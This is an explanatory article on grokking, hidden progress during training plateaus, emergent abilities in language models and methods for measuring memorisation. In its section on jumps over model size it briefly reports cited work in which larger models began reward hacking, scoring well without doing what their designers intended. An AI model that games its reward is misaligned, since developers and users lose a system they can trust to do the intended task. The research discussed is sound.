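# Measuring memorisation and hidden learning before a neural network suddenly generalises

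## What a sudden learning jump is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network answers a set of examples correctly. Its performance on examples it wasn't trained on usually improves along the way. In some experiments, though, the network gets every training example right early on but keeps failing on new ones for a long time, then starts getting them right within a fairly short stretch of training. Researchers call this grokking, or delayed generalisation.

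*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small network that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no built-in indication that 8 comes after 7. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800 (30%) formed the training set. The remaining 9,000 or so formed the test set, on which the network never trained.

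For each pair, the network produces 113 raw scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit counts as the network's answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Loss is a finer measure, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, and an accuracy below 1%. Loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, but it can rise far above 4.7 if the network is confident in wrong answers.

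At each training step, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the training examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so each step in their run was one epoch. Many other experiments split the data into batches, so one epoch contains many steps.

Their optimiser also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, write the rule as

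θ(next) = (1 − ηλ) θ − η g

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, λ for the strength of the decay and g for the change that the optimiser derives from the loss. In the modular-addition run η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so each step multiplied every weight by 0.999. A thousand such steps, with nothing in the loss pushing back, would leave a weight at 37% of its starting size. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, tracks the overall effect.

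The network had fitted its training set by about epoch 1,400, but its test accuracy stayed low. Training loss and test loss barely changed for the next 8,000 epochs. Test loss suddenly began to fall around epoch 9,400, and test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% at roughly epoch 10,000. The finished network had a test loss of about 0.00000024, which means it assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct answers for pairs it had never trained on.

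The sum of squared weights fell steadily during the plateau, while both losses stayed flat, and then fell faster during the jump. Meanwhile, the network was forming a circuit that adds numbers by rotating them around a circle. Researchers can study such changes afterwards if they save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at chosen moments of training.

### The first report

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on some of the entries in tables of operations on abstract symbols, then tested whether it could fill in the rest. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network saw half the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries took close to a million steps to reach that level, and improved very little before step 100,000.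 The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again.

Less data lengthened the wait before the network generalised but didn't make the final result worse, whereas a network with fewer examples normally ends up less accurate. Power and colleagues trained networks on a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% of the entries raised the median time to 99% accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% down to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. On some tables the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised, even with 95% of the entries in its training set.

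Weight decay matters a great deal to many of these experiments, but it is not part of the definition of a sudden learning jump. Power and colleagues turned it off in the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. Nanda and colleagues saw no jump in their set-up without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. The results probably differ because the set-ups do. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove for a very simple model that delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay, and that too much weight decay can keep the network from ever reaching the target accuracy.

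It is less clear how far the phenomenon extends beyond such puzzles. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression. But according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) offers a partial counterexample. In several ordinary training set-ups, networks learned to handle adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them, long after they had learned to handle the normal test set. Whether this counts as grokking depends on which examples are used to measure generalisation.

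### How long is the delay?

The generalisation delay is the training time between fitting the training set and reaching a chosen test accuracy:

delay = T(test) − T(train)

Here T(train) is usually the first moment at which training accuracy reaches 99%. For the modular-addition run, the delay is about 8,500 epochs. T(test) depends on the chosen threshold for test accuracy. Truong and colleagues use 99%. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use 98% because some of their networks stayed just above 98% for many epochs before catching up with their training accuracy, and they did not want to count that slow final rise as grokking.

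The choice can decide whether a run shows grokking at all, and the simple model of Gning and Dohmatob makes it easy to see why. Each example in it has one weak feature that determines the label and many random features that are unrelated to it. The model can exploit accidents in the random features to fit its training set. Its test accuracy is

Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where θ is the contribution of the informative feature, ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights on the random ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A ratio of 0 means 50% accuracy, a ratio of 1.64 means 95%, and 99% takes a ratio of 2.33. Suppose there are nine random features for every ten training examples, and that weight decay has a strength of 0.15 on the rescaled measure that the theory uses. The ratio then settles near 1.9 and test accuracy near 97%. With a target of 95%, this is a textbook case of delayed generalisation. With a target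 of 99%, the same run is a failure.

The recorded date of a jump also depends on how accuracy is measured. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) mostly evaluated test accuracy every 200 epochs, so it can record a jump up to 200 epochs late and miss a brief rise and relapse between two evaluations. Accuracy can also cross the threshold repeatedly, so *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) counts a jump only when accuracy stays at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row.

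The measured date of memorisation can depend on how the network is scored. Song and Ye trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When they timed how fast the networks fitted random labels, memorisation appeared two to fourteen times faster if they scored the networks with dropout off rather than on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to report continuous quantities, such as loss and weight norm, alongside any delay.

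*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) labels a run "did not grok" if it doesn't reach 99% test accuracy within its training budget. It reports how many runs succeeded but leaves the others out of the average delay, so the slowest runs are the most likely to be missing from that average. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) selects its baseline runs much more strictly. It requires a long minimum gap between 99% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, followed by a climb in test accuracy from 55% to 75% that takes less than a fifth of that minimum. Of 1,000 runs, 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end and only 105 met all the criteria. This selection is sensible for collecting clean examples of a jump, but it would be a poor way to test a warning signal because it excludes every run in which the signal could have been a false alarm.

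### Jumps over time, model size and data

People also speak of sudden jumps in graphs whose horizontal axis is model size or dataset size rather than training time. These graphs compare separately trained networks instead of following one network as it learns, so a jump means that networks on one side of a certain size can do something that networks on the other side cannot.

Model size gets the most attention in discussions of large AI systems. Nanda and colleagues cite work in which increasing the number of weights by as little as 30% led to reward hacking, where a system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Song and Ye trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. The smallest learned neither the training set nor the test set, somewhat larger ones generalised straight away, and only even larger ones generalised after a delay.

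Generalisation also has thresholds in dataset size. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, those given 10% or 20% of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs, those given 30–50% generalised suddenly after a delay, and those given 60% or more generalised immediately. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) explains such a threshold as the smallest amount of data that determines a well-structured internal representation of the symbols.

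These kinds of jump are easy to confuse, partly because one can produce another. Suppose every network stops training after 100,000 steps, and networks with less data need longer to generalise. A graph of final accuracy against dataset size will then rise sharply at the size where the time needed to generalise drops below 100,000 steps. Some of the networks trained on less data than that may only have needed more time. Researchers developed most of the measures described below for jumps over training time within a single network.

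### Memorising and generalising at once

A network can memorise and generalise at the same time. Memorisation means fitting particular training examples using information specific to them, while generalisation means performing correctly on examples outside the training set. A network therefore need not stop memorising when it starts to generalise.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, showed this by training small networks on half of all modular addition pairs, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. No rule of arithmetic predicts those labels, so a network can reproduce them only by memorising. Without regularisation, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and also answered nearly all the test pairs correctly. With enough weight decay, test accuracy stayed near 100% but training accuracy levelled off around 65%, because the networks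 now gave the arithmetically correct answers to the corrupted examples, which counted as errors against the random labels.

Other settings produced networks that memorised without generalising, and very strong weight decay produced networks that did neither. So 100% training accuracy does not show how a network gets its answers. A network with poor test accuracy may still have learned something general. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on networks that had memorised corrupted labels, where probes (simple readouts attached to a network's internal activity) could generalise better than the network's own answers.

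A sudden jump raises the practical questions of what is changing inside the network during the plateau and whether anyone could have predicted the jump. These questions matter for safety because an ability that appears abruptly leaves the developers of an AI system little time to test for it or prepare safeguards.

The modular-addition experiment shows how hard the second question is. Nanda and colleagues repeated their run from five different random starting points. All five networks had finished memorising by around epoch 1,400 but jumped at different times, so the time of memorisation alone could not predict the time of the jump. The researchers could explain the jump in detail afterwards, but wrote that they had no general way to predict when such a transition would happen.

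## Why performance curves can stay flat while a network learns

A performance curve can stay flat while a network learns because the score is too crude to show that the network's answers are getting better. A finer score reveals this progress. The curve can also stay flat because the answers have not improved yet, even though the weights are moving towards a solution, and in that case a finer score does not help.

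### Scores that hide improvement

Accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right, not on how close it was. Suppose that early in training a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and a wrong answer 0.02. Later, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.46. The network answers wrongly both times, so its accuracy hasn't changed, although the correct answer has become 45 times as likely and the loss on this example has fallen from 4.6 to 0.8. If 0.01 of probability then moves from the wrong answer to the correct one, the network gets the example right. When this happens for many test examples at about the same time, the accuracy curve jumps.

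Long answers produce the same effect in another way. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that it counts only if all ten are right, and that mistakes on different tokens are independent:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
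| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large a step, adds 49. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to question a well-known claim about language models. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger models suddenly have. The horizontal axis in those graphs is model size, but the argument works equally well for training time. If the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, the chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly too, and the chance of getting L tokens right is roughly

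p(N)^L

which can look like a sudden jump when L is large. Small test sets make the jump look sharper still. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 will usually score exactly zero on a test of 200 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. When they counted only exactly correct answers, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they counted how many tokens in the same answers needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, the researchers found that over 92% of the abilities listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives a point only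 if the correct option has the highest probability. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. These networks improved smoothly with size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

This is good evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump, but it does not show that every jump comes from one. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

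Later work found some jumps in performance that remain when the score is changed. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the squared error of the probabilities. All three scores improved markedly only after the model's loss on its general training text had dropped below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, can split into a group that solves a task and a group that fails it, which is one sign of a real divide.

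Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply for changes over training time in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and tracked the probability each model assigned to the correct next token in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. This probability stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the rise may have been gradual on a finer scale, but 1,000 steps is under 1% of the full run.

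Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the jump's cause in the language models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the jump reflected a change inside the model and not only how performance was scored. The models were small, with at most 410 million weights, and the tasks were simple.

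By 2026 the dispute was less about whether emergent abilities are real than about which ones are. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the answer depends on the task and on the course of the model's learning. The metric and a change in mechanism can both contribute to the same jump. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, a network may gradually learn several ingredients, combine them into a new mechanism, and then be scored by a pass-or-fail test that registers only the final result.

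An average score can also hide changes in its parts. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. If accuracy on the easy half falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while accuracy on the hard half rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall score stays at 0.5. Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), networks learned many small logical tasks at once. The loss on each task dropped sharply at a different time, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single task.

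### A task that gives no partial credit

Scoring cannot explain every plateau. Loss is a smooth score, yet the test loss in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition run was nearly flat for thousands of epochs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied how this can happen on a task called sparse parity.

Each example is a random string of n bits, which it is convenient to write as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k particular bits, and the network has to work out which ones. With n = 50 and k = 3, for instance, the label might be the product of bits 3, 17 and 41. There are 19,600 possible sets of three. Each new example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain, so about 20 examples usually contain enough information to identify the right one. For methods like gradient descent, though, finding it takes far more work, and the number of steps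 grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k. (The precise result assumes some noise. Without noise there is an algebraic shortcut, but networks probably don't use it, since Barak and colleagues found that they could also learn from partly wrong labels, which defeat the shortcut.)

The task is hard because a guess with two of the three bits right scores no better than a guess with none right. Suppose a learner guesses bits 3, 17 and 20 when the correct bits are 3, 17 and 41. When its answer is multiplied by the true label, bits 3 and 17 each appear twice and cancel out, which leaves the product of bits 20 and 41. That product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the guess agrees with the label on exactly 50% of examples.

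Barak and colleagues trained many types of network on small versions of the task, with up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant. Every training step used new random examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. For almost all types of network, the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

### Evidence against lucky guessing

Several results from Barak and colleagues are evidence against the idea that nothing useful happens during the plateau. On that explanation, the randomness in training would simply change the weights until the network found the right bits by chance.

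On small problems, training time grew as a power of the total number of bits, n, with a larger power when more bits were relevant. A blind search through possible weights should instead take time that grows exponentially with n. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, whereas a program that tried sets of bits at random would finish about 7% of its runs within a tenth of the median time.

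The initial weights largely determined how long the plateau would last, although the loss curve did not show this. Runs that started from the same weights but trained on different random examples finished at similar times, while runs that started from different weights finished at very different times.

If training were a random search, a network with a thousand times as many neurons could try a thousand times as many guesses in parallel, so it should learn correspondingly faster. Barak and colleagues tested networks with up to three million neurons and found no such speed-up. Training time levelled off beyond a certain width.

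### How the gradient finds the relevant bits

Barak and colleagues attribute the hidden progress to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Even when the network's answers are no better than chance, the gradient can differ between the weights for relevant bits and those for irrelevant bits.

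Take a single neuron that adds up its inputs, all with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the loss be minus the label times the output. The gradient for the weight on bit i is then minus the average of

label × bit i

where examples with a negative sum count as zero. If bit i is relevant, it already appears in the label, so the two copies cancel and leave a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly each product is correlated with the sum being positive. Mathematicians call such correlations Fourier coefficients, and here the coefficients for the shorter products are larger. The Fourier gap is the difference in size between the coefficients for relevant bits and those for irrelevant ones.

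With five input bits, two of them relevant, the gradient has size 0.1875 for the two relevant weights and 0.0625 for the other three, and the two groups have opposite signs. The first training step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest. This neuron is too simple to compute the parity, but its gradient already shows which bits are relevant.

The gap is much smaller in larger problems. For this neuron it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), and telling it apart from random variation takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With 51 bits, four of them relevant, that is about 130,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

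The process takes a long time when each step uses only a few examples because progress, though present from the first step, is at first smaller than the noise. The gap pushes a relevant weight steadily in one direction, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, t. The random variation partly cancels out, so its effect grows only in proportion to the square root of t. Suppose the steady push is 0.01 per step and the random part is 1. After 100 steps, the push has contributed 1 and the noise about 10. After 10,000 steps, each has contributed about 100, and after a million, the push has contributed about ten times as much as the noise.

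The theory does not account for all the experimental results. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires specially chosen starting weights and batches so large that a single step can identify the relevant bits, but many networks in the experiments learned with only one example per step. In numerical checks on small cases, other starting weights gave similar gaps. In one type of network the gap grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

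### Slow growth and a sudden finish

The Fourier gap shows how the relevant weights get ahead, but not why the error then falls so abruptly. A toy case with three equal weights makes this easier to see. The network's output is their product, w × w × w, and the task is to make it large. Raising one factor of a product helps in proportion to the other factors, so each weight grows at the rate

dw/dt = w²

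Starting from w = 0.01, the solution is w = 1/(100 − t):

| Time | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

The weight has doubled by time 50 and grown tenfold by time 90, but the output is still only 0.001. Almost all the visible change comes in the last few units of time, even though the weights follow the same equation throughout.

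Barak and colleagues proved a similar result for an idealised network trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no random variation. The network divides the n input bits into k equal groups, each containing exactly one relevant bit. It computes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the sums together. Only the weights on the relevant bits change during training. When there are three such weights and they start out equal, they follow the equation above.

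Let T(0.49) be the time at which the error first falls to 49%, and T(0) the time at which it reaches zero. For k of at least 3, the theorem states that

T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O(m^(1−k/2))

where m is the number of bits in each group and O(…) stands for a quantity at most proportional to the expression in brackets. As the groups get larger, the share of the time that the network spends at 49% error or more approaches 100%. If all the weights start at 1 and there are three groups, that share is about 67% for groups of 100 bits and about 97% for groups of 10,000.

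The error stays so high because the irrelevant weights in each group together affect its sum much more than the one relevant weight does. In a group of 100, the sum has the right sign about 58% of the time after the relevant weight has doubled from 1 to 2. The final answer depends on the product of all three groups' signs, so it is right only about 50.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

### The first progress measures

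Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" for any quantity that depends on the current state of training and helps predict how much longer training will take. A purely random search has no progress measure, because its past failures carry no information about when it will succeed. The definition is very broad, so if a program checks every possible set of bits in a fixed order, the number of sets it has checked so far is a progress measure.

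The appendix to their paper tracks three more informative quantities. One is the Fourier gap itself. Another is the size of the weights on the relevant bits, which grew gradually while the loss stayed flat. The loss began to fall only once those weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones. To use this measure, however, a researcher must already know which bits are relevant. The third is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value,

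ρ = max |w(t) − w(0)|

which requires no such knowledge. During the plateau it grew in a way that random movement alone would not produce. Barak and colleagues plotted ρ alongside the loss but did not use it to forecast when a run would succeed, so it is evidence of hidden progress rather than a tested warning signal.

Later researchers use the term "progress measure" more narrowly. Barez and colleagues use it to mean a quantity inside the model that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. Researchers usually derive the measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did with restricted and excluded loss in their modular-addition network.

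Barak and colleagues found that a network can also grok sparse parity when it is trained on a limited set of examples instead of fresh ones, with a suitable amount of weight decay.

In grokking, the training loss can also stay flat because it measures only how confident the network is on the training examples, so it can hold steady while the answers to other examples change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) showed this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, using small networks that added numbers modulo 31. They chose the interval from step 4,500 to step 12,000 in advance, then tested it on 20 new runs. During that interval, the network in every run kept all its training answers correct and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They used an unusual optimiser that took steps of a fixed length however small the gradient, so the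 weights could keep moving even when the loss hardly changed.

### When a flat curve hides nothing

These results show that a network can make progress while its performance curve stays flat, but they do not show that this usually happens. Some of the smaller Pythia models had still not learned to continue a repeated sequence by the end of training. Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task in which each output bit was the parity of some of the input bits. With 32 input bits, the networks learned little beyond the simplest patterns in 10,000 steps. A longer run might have succeeded, but a flat curve alone is not enough to determine whether it would have.

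For some problems, training for longer is not a realistic solution. For example, gradient descent cannot learn parities in general in any reasonable number of steps if the number of relevant bits can grow with the length of the input. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a state in which a model has in a sense learned half of a parity problem, and argues that getting any further may still be very difficult.

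Similar plateaus can also have different causes. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) examines networks that learn through fixed random feedback connections. It describes plateaus where the loss was close to that of a constant guess. On some, the networks responded to different inputs in almost the same way. On another, their responses differed and their weights were already well aligned with the feedback. Parity tasks do not always produce a plateau. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, the error of some wide networks fell from the start. When there is a plateau, known progress measures may give little warning of its end, as *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* found on a task of deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even.

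In the toy case, a flat output curve does not show whether the output will later take off. If the three weights start at −0.01 instead of 0.01, the equation is the same and the weights still rise, but they follow w = −1/(100 + t) and approach zero without ever reaching it. (If they start slightly unequal, one of them eventually crosses zero and the output can take off.) In both versions the weights move steadily from the beginning, and the output stays within 0.001 of zero until time 90. By time 100 the output has taken off in the version that started at 0.01, but it never does in the other.

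## Telling memorised examples from understood ones

A network that answers a training example correctly may have stored that one answer, or it may have learned something that would have produced the answer anyway. To tell which, researchers use several methods to estimate how the network would have answered if it had never trained on that example.

### Training again without the example

Vitaly Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by comparing a network trained with an example to one trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write this leave-one-out score as

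mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained on S) − P(correct on i, trained on S without i)

where S is the training set and i is one labelled example in it. Both terms are probabilities because training depends on chance, for instance on the random starting weights. Some invented numbers for a network that sorts photographs show how the score behaves:

| Training picture | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Score |
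|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| A cat seen from below | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| A cat with the label "truck" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| A hopelessly blurred cat | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The network recognises the typical cat from what it has learned about other cats. It predicts the given labels for the cat seen from below and the picture wrongly labelled "truck" only if it has trained on those pictures. The blurred cat also has a low score, but because the network never learns it, so a low score does not prove understanding.

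Estimating the score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example, or five million runs for a set of 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang needed far fewer because they trained every network on a random 70% of the data, so each run counted as a run "with" for the examples it included and a run "without" for the rest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 networks, so each picture was present in about 1,400 runs and absent from about 600. They also tried a method that needs less computation, in which they trained one network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This failed completely to find the memorised examples, apparently because most of the memorising happens in the earlier layers.

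About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Many were mislabelled or strange, but others were simply rare. Removing all the high-scoring pictures from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. So memorising can help a network generalise. Feldman attributes this to the long tail of rare cases in real data. If a training set contains only one picture of an unusual kind of object, the network cannot distinguish a useful rarity from a mistake, so it has to store both to do well on the rare cases in the test set. Consistent with this, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test pictures whose accuracy depended strongly on particular memorised training pictures. For 1,298 of them, it depended on only one.

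Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same subtraction to text. They replaced "correct" with the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. One news text in capital letters scored 0.65. A notice about new stock options, one of many that differed only in the company and the figures, scored 0.04, because models that had not trained on it had trained on others like it. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). The score thus measures dependence on one particular document, and it can be near zero for a much-copied text that a model has memorised.

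Memorisation in these models grew during training. For 59% of the news articles, the score rose at every stage Zhang and colleagues measured, and no article's score clearly fell. In a network that groks, the score should instead drop from near 1 during the plateau, when the network would fail on a pair of numbers left out of training, to about 0 after the jump, when it would get the pair right.

That drop would give no advance warning, however, because the average score is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy, which researchers already plot. Averaged over the training set, the first term of the formula is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on left-out examples, which is roughly the test accuracy. The shortcut of training on random subsets could also mislead. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of all pairs, so a 70% subset would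 hold 21% of them, and their networks trained on 20% did not generalise in the time allowed. A researcher using the shortcut might conclude that the original network had memorised its answers when it had learned the rule.

A model that never trains on a certain text may at first become better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and later become worse, as it overfits to other texts. Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with and without the text at the same epoch, so it counts this later decline as memorisation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a stricter measure, "contextual" memorisation, which compares the loss of the model trained on the text with the lowest loss that the model without it reached at any epoch. For example, if the loss is 2.4 with the text and 2.8 without it, but was 2.3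 without it some epochs earlier, counterfactual memorisation has begun but contextual memorisation has not.

The other refinement needs no retraining. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses checkpoints from a single run to compare the model's improvement on a batch it has just trained on with its improvement on held-out examples over the same interval. If the score rises by 0.30 on the batch and 0.10 on the held-out examples, the estimated memorisation is 0.20. The method assumes that both scores would have risen by the same amount if the model had not trained on the batch.

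### Reciting the training text

With large language models, researchers more often give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it reproduces what follows word for word. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used the first 32 tokens of each sequence as the prompt and compared the model's next 32 tokens with the original. Their memorisation score is the share of positions at which the two match, and a sequence counts as memorised, or extractable, only if all 32 match. In one example, the original text continues "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, for a score of 0.7. Because the score compares tokens by position, one extra word near the start can greatly lower the score of an otherwise faithful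 copy.

Biderman and colleagues wanted to know early in training which sequences the finished model would memorise. They applied the test to seven checkpoints of the Pythia language models. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, the first checkpoint came after 23 million of about 146 million training sequences. The finished model could still recite 92% of the sequences that this checkpoint could, but these shared sequences made up only 51% of those the finished model could recite from the same early stretch of data. That share passed 90% only at the sixth checkpoint, when most of the training was over. Small models were worse predictors of what big ones would memorise. The fully trained model with 70 million weights could recite only 20% of the sequences that the 12-billion-weight model could.

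Part of this lateness comes from the scoring rule, because a test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row hides gradual improvement. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the loss on 128 sequences per model. In the billion-weight Pythia model, the loss on texts it would eventually memorise diverged from the loss on comparison texts within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised texts, almost double the share in the comparison texts. Eichin and colleagues also failed to reproduce 10–20% of the recitations on Biderman and colleagues' list. They think small numerical differences between computers changed a few tokens, which is enough to fail a test that allows no errors.

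A model that can complete a passage verbatim has not necessarily memorised it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages whose second half the models could produce from the first. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again. The new models could still complete up to 40% of them. The researchers checked a random sample of these surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. When they deleted anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, about 1% of the completions survived, and these were mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another language model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that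 many of the passages it could recite were software licences and other boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately trained models to recite a new text they had never seen intact, using many damaged copies of it, for example with half of the tokens replaced at random. These models seem to have memorised the text, even though a search of their training data for its exact words would find nothing.

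Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheap check for common phrases. After "The murder was committed by", a model may write "John Doe" because it is a stock placeholder name, not because it remembers a particular document. They compute

P(s | p) / P(s)

where P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation s after its own prompt p, and P(s) is its average probability after prompts drawn at random from the training data. Suppose the first probability is 0.2. If the average is 0.1, the ratio is only 2 and the phrase is simply common. If the average is one in a million, the ratio is 200,000 and the continuation belongs to that prompt. In the largest models they tested from the OPT and Llama families, 55–90% of the sequences that a plain extraction test would call memorised turned out to be common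 in this sense. For 50 passages Tiwari and colleagues also trained a separate model without each one, and their ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. That is reasonable agreement for a much cheaper test, though 50 passages and one small model are a thin basis for trusting it elsewhere.

### Planting wrong answers

Mislabelled examples let researchers watch memorising and generalising separately within one run, as in the modular-addition experiments of Doshi and colleagues with 35% random labels. Let q be the share of wrong labels that the network reproduces. Once it has learned the rule, its training accuracy is about

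0.65 + 0.35 q

so a training accuracy of 82.5% means that it has memorised half of the wrong labels.

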